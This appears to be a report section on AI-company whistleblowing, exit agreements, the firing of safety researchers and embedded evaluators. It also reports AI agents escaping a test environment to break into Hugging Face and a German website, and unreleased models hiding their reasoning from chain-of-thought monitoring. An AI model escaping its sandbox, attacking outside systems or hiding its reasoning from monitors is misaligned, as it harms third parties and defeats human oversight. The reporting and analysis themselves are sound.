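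The press accounts don't say what the metrics measured. LatestLY's *Elon Musk’s xAI Sued by Former Engineer Over Grok Safety Whistleblowing Claims* says the aim was to skip mandatory testing, which is not quite the same as avoiding an audit. Some EU duties apply mainly to models trained with very large amounts of computing power. A developer could also avoid those duties by understating that amount, which would be false evidence about which rules apply to a model rather than how it behaves.

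Kim says he complained repeatedly inside the company and that Ba fired him in September 2025, just before Kim was due to present his safety findings to its leaders. The Spokesman-Review's *Musk's xAI accused of illegally firing engineer who raised safety concerns* reports that xAI and SpaceX did not immediately comment. Kim could win by proving that Ba punished him for his other complaints about Grok, so the court might never decide whether anyone misrepresented the metrics.

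Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, said on a podcast in May 2024 that the chief executive, Sam Altman, had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's formal safety processes. Two current directors defended him against criticism from former directors. According to Business Insider, they cited a review in which the law firm WilmerHale went through 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. According to OpenAI's summary of that review, the old board did not remove Altman over product safety. That statement about the board's reasons doesn't settle whether he had told the directors the truth.

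The clearest admission of misleading test results concerns performance, not safety. In January 2026 Yann LeCun, who had recently left his job as Meta's chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* that the company had fudged the results for its Llama 4 models a little by using different versions for different benchmarks. A developer could do the same with safety tests, for example by reporting one version's refusal rate alongside the coding score of another version that refuses less often.

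Outsiders have exposed more than insiders have about AI agents that act without permission. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed its part only after Hugging Face announced the breach. Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) later asked OpenAI why it had not disclosed that its agents had hijacked a German website. Outside researchers think OpenAI knew about the hijacking by June. In November, nonprofit groups sued five AI developers over such incidents. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) says that developers were investigating thousands of these incidents by then.

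Whether OpenAI's silence made any of its safety documents misleading depends on what they claimed. Outsiders caught the hacks largely because the agents left traces on other people's computers. That isn't very reassuring, because deleting a failed test from a system card leaves no trace outside the company.

### Broken commitments and general warnings

Insiders have had more success in exposing broken commitments, perhaps because anyone can compare a public promise with what happened. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, told the *New York Times* that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in India without approval from the two companies' joint safety board. Microsoft denied this, then confirmed it after the article appeared.

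Fortune reports that former OpenAI employees, including Kokotajlo, filed a court brief accusing the company of abandoning its nonprofit roots and the mission that had attracted them. They filed it in a lawsuit brought by Musk, an OpenAI co-founder. In May 2026 a jury rejected Musk's claim that the company had strayed from its mission.

General warnings from insiders have become common. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that some AI researchers thought their products had a meaningful chance of wiping out humanity, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which carries a *Wall Street Journal* report. David Robinson, who had overseen OpenAI's safety reports, called for safety measures like those of the nuclear industry, according to 630 KHOW's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026).

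*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that the sources who described unreleased models hiding their reasoning also gave Axios broader warnings. Some thought that researchers could learn to control the most advanced models, while others wanted companies to stop training new ones. Several employees said that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. IBTimes UK reports that Representative Greg Casar responded to the article by saying that Americans deserved to hear directly from these employees.

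An insider can give a general warning like this without revealing a secret or knowing what another team's tests found. But nobody can check it the way they could check whether a raw file is missing, and the company can answer with an equally general promise. OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said it might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us". Specific allegations may therefore be scarce more because insiders don't feel safe making them than because the safety evidence is accurate.

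### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement, which forbade them ever to criticise the company or to mention that the agreement existed. Employees who refused to sign could lose shares that had already vested.

Kokotajlo refused, although his vested shares were worth about $1.7 million, most of his wealth. On paper, he stood to lose more by just keeping the right to criticise the company than the engineer in the basic model risked by reporting.

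OpenAI could apparently cancel vested shares, so neither vesting nor leaving made it safe to talk. This differs from the earlier model, in which insiders lose less by reporting once their shares vest. OpenAI's shares also did not trade publicly, so former employees could normally sell only when the company organised a sale and let them take part.

Altman said that he was embarrassed, that he had not known about the clause and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares. Vox then published company documents with his signature that allowed OpenAI to take back vested shares. His signature doesn't prove that he knew, because executives sign many documents they haven't read closely. But it isn't very reassuring that OpenAI never took back shares, because it would not have needed to if the threat kept everyone quiet.

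Within days, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested shares, and it released most of them from their promises not to criticise the company. According to Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, it also created a hotline for raising concerns anonymously.

In June 2024 a group of current and former employees published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Most of them came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, and about half signed anonymously, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). They argued that ordinary whistleblower protections were inadequate because they focus on illegal conduct, while no law yet covered many of the risks from AI. The letter, which VentureBeat printed in full, asked AI companies to commit to four things:

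- They would not forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by taking away vested shares.
- They would let staff report concerns anonymously to the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
- They would support a culture of open criticism.
- They would not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

The last request goes further than California's SB 53, which doesn't protect disclosures to the public. But it would protect them only after the insider had tried the other routes. An engineer who found three failed tests missing from a system card would first have to report the omission internally or to a regulator, and then judge when those attempts had failed.

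In July 2024, lawyers for OpenAI whistleblowers alleged in a complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that the company's agreements made employees give up their right to whistleblower rewards and get the company's consent before giving information to the authorities (Improve the News, *OpenAI Whistleblowers Allege NDAs Prevent Airing of Safety Concerns*). SEC rules forbid such terms, as the earlier case of KBR showed. OpenAI said that its policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures and that it had already changed its exit agreements. The complaint doesn't seem to have led to any public action by the SEC.

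In a letter, Senator Schatz's office pointed out that OpenAI required its suppliers to ban retaliation and provide channels for whistleblowers, and asked whether OpenAI did the same itself.

Kokotajlo also told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on people at OpenAI who tried to publish research on the risks of highly capable AI, and said that the communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what was appropriate to publish. OpenAI did not respond to the magazine. If he was right, a safety document could be misleading even if no one changed a result, because staff would learn which results were not worth writing up.

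### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. The company says they mishandled sensitive information. The researchers say they did nothing outside their jobs, and Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety before its commercial interests.

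All three had argued for keeping AI models easy to monitor. Researchers monitor them partly by reading a model's chain of thought, the notes it writes while it works through a problem. OpenAI had recently changed its models so they could think longer before writing each part of these notes. *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem*, from Understanding AI, explains that this change seems to make the models more capable but may also make their reasoning harder to follow.

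OpenAI has acknowledged that GPT-6 Astra, its most advanced public model, is harder to monitor. The three researchers therefore disagreed with the company mainly about which models to build and how much to tell outsiders. They have not publicly accused it of producing false safety evidence.

In August, Balesni helped write a proposal for companies to avoid designs that would stop people from reading the chain of thought. He says OpenAI allowed him to discuss it with Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it. Korbak was meanwhile OpenAI's technical contact for METR, which was investigating the attack on Hugging Face. METR had hired Greenblatt to help, and Korbak wrote to him on OpenAI's messaging system and on Signal, an encrypted app.

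On 1 September the news site The Information published a story about Astra's design, and OpenAI began to look for the source. Balesni says the company's investigators suspected Greenblatt. The investigators asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones, and found that some had set their Signal messages to disappear. About a week later OpenAI called each of the three to a separate meeting at 2 pm and fired them. Greenblatt and the three researchers all deny leaking confidential information.

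| Researcher | Reason the researcher says OpenAI gave | Researcher's reply | OpenAI's public position |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Korbak | He communicated with METR through channels that OpenAI had not approved | Talking to METR was his job, and disappearing messages are a basic security practice | It had not approved Signal, but Signal was not the only reason |
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | He never shared company secrets | The three broke clear policies on sensitive information |
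| Wang | She opened an executive's email | She had asked for her access to be removed, opened the email by mistake and reported it within minutes | It had no problem with the access itself |

Korbak, Wang and Balesni set out their case in a letter to OpenAI's safety bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, which they published on 8 October. They wrote that if normal conduct could suddenly lead to dismissal, "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is". They asked the company to keep its promise to bring in outside auditors, to keep its models easy to monitor, to let its researchers talk openly with safety organisations, and to set clear rules on how employees may do so.

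OpenAI answered the next day that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It said that the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out, and that it could not do its work without "a high degree of trust" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It later referred to a "pattern of misconduct" (The Hans India, *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*). A research leader told staff that the company "strongly agreed" with the letter's recommendations.

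Wiblin argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that the three different reasons made the firings look like a pretext. That inference seems too quick, because an investigation into one leak could easily turn up different violations by different people. As the blogger Zvi notes, a company may also have legal, ethical or practical reasons not to publish what it found. But that doesn't explain why OpenAI would keep the details from the people it dismissed, who say they never received a written explanation of what information they had mishandled.

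OpenAI has not published its investigators' findings, and it is unclear what its policy on Signal was at the time or exactly what it had allowed Balesni to share. The disappearing messages make the dispute harder to settle because deleted conversations can't be used as evidence for either side. The public evidence doesn't establish which account is right.

Employees who stayed at OpenAI mostly face the same uncertainty. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to outsiders. He has an interest in saying so, but the fear would be reasonable even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals, because a colleague who doesn't know which conduct led to them has to avoid anything that resembles it. On 31 October, twenty House Democrats asked Altman to protect whistleblowers and to keep the company's models paused until independent oversight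 existed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*).

In April 2024, OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, over an alleged leak. He said that he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, and that OpenAI had really dismissed him for warning the board about weak security.

The *Wall Street Journal* reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed a vice-president the previous month who had opposed its plan to allow erotic conversations in ChatGPT. The company said that she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she denied, and that her departure was unrelated to any concern she had raised. The evidence behind the accusation is not public. Her objection concerned a product decision, not false test results.

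### Policies on raising concerns

On paper, OpenAI's protections for staff are fairly good. In October 2024 it published its policy on raising concerns, which forbids retaliation and tells employees how to report anonymously. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risks, found that only OpenAI, of the seven developers it assessed, had published its full whistleblowing policy.

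Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is its framework for managing catastrophic risk. The October 2024 version let staff report possible breaches anonymously. In it, Anthropic also promised that non-disparagement agreements would not stop anyone from raising safety concerns or revealing that they had signed one. A few months earlier, the company had admitted that some of its severance agreements contained non-disparagement clauses.

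OpenAI's policy covers a wider range of complaints, but Anthropic's promise applied more directly to one kind of false safety evidence, a false claim to have followed the framework. It also directly addressed the secrecy that had surrounded OpenAI's exit agreements. Neither policy helps much if an employee believes the company will find another reason to dismiss her.

There is little public evidence on whether staff know about these policies or trust them. The people who spoke to Mills were not a representative sample, and they were willing to talk to a reporter. Korbak and colleagues say that 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier, so many staff were willing to criticise the speed of AI development under their company's name. But signing a petition with hundreds of colleagues is much safer than being the only person who reports a missing result. A developer could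 find out more by asking employees, as England's NHS staff survey does, whether they feel safe to speak up and whether they think the organisation would act.

### Embedded evaluators

Some developers have begun letting outside safety assessors work inside the company. In October 2026 Anthropic agreed to give METR staff "employee-like access", including office space, hardware and internal tools. It told its employees to share information with them, except in certain categories such as model architectures (the internal designs of its models), which Anthropic said carried a high risk of leaking.

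OpenAI ran a pilot in which researchers from METR and Redwood assessed its safety systems. METR said that OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share.

An embedded evaluator could be a very good channel for the employee in the last section, who knows that a system card leaves out three failed tests. She could suggest that METR ask for the complete results of all twelve tests. If METR routinely made such requests without a tip, they would hide hers, as unprompted inspections do. METR could then compare the files with the card and combine what she knew with what other employees had noticed.

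This would solve two problems that earlier whistleblowers faced. The employee wouldn't have to take documents out of the building or prove that the omission was deliberate before anyone looked at it. Being wrong would also do her little harm, since METR might find that another team had fixed the fault and repeated the tests.

The channel still depends on the developer, which invites the evaluators and decides what they can publish. Unlike a regulator, METR cannot force a company to correct a system card. If it finds the three failures and the company redacts them, the public is no better informed. Banning redactions would be unreasonable because some protect real secrets. A better rule would always let the evaluator say what kind of material is missing and whether it would change the conclusion, as METR could when it reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report.

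Employees also need to know they can speak to the evaluators safely. SB 53 does not protect reports to outside evaluators, so employees would have to rely mainly on their company's word. Altman called employee-like access for evaluators "a great idea" on 12 September, less than three weeks before OpenAI dismissed its contact for METR. Koch, who is not a neutral observer because he helps AI whistleblowers, argues that the dismissals show why voluntary promises are not enough. Wang says she worries that employees will be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on".

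Even if OpenAI had other reasons to dismiss Korbak, it was a bad time to be vague about them. The value of embedded evaluators depends heavily on casual conversations, and employees who are unsure of the rules will probably only answer direct questions.

### The case for secrecy

Developers have strong reasons to restrict what their staff can say. A design that makes models more capable could be worth billions of dollars to a rival, and a company can't take it back once it leaks. Spying is also a concern. A few weeks before the dismissals, authorities arrested a Saudi national for allegedly bugging OpenAI's meeting rooms, according to the Free Press Journal.

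Leaks can also make AI more dangerous, because rivals who learn that a less transparent design works better may copy it. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called the story about Astra's design "confused", but said he was worried about starting a race to build models that nobody can monitor. Someone who shares his worry could reasonably want to keep such a design secret.

The same secrecy makes it harder to prevent the race, because companies can't agree to avoid a design unless they can describe it to each other, at least roughly. Balesni says he described the property that mattered, whether people can read the model's reasoning, and left out how the design worked. If so, that seems like a sensible compromise.

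OpenAI had a similar argument about METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Mia Glaese, the vice-president in charge of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing the company's intellectual property, while Korbak worried that METR would not get enough access. Both concerns were legitimate. OpenAI eventually allowed a limited inquiry, and METR's report still contained enough detail to alarm the public and prompt Coxon's resignation.

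An employee can usually report false safety evidence without revealing much about how the model works. If a system card leaves out three of twelve tests, for example, an investigator mainly needs the dates, scores and model versions. Anthropic excludes architectures from what staff may tell METR, but this would rarely hinder such a report. It would matter much more if the employee thought that a new design had made a safety test unreliable, for example because the model no longer wrote down the reasoning that the test relied on. METR could look for signs of this in the model's behaviour, but it might not know where to look.

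Developers could reduce the uncertainty by listing which information staff may share, with which evaluators and on which apps. Such a list would take almost no effort and would protect company secrets as well as employees. It would be especially useful if developers stopped releasing their most capable models and used them only internally, an option that OpenAI and Anthropic staff have debated, according to Mills. Outsiders could not test those models, so the public would depend almost entirely on insiders and embedded evaluators to learn whether the safety evidence was true.
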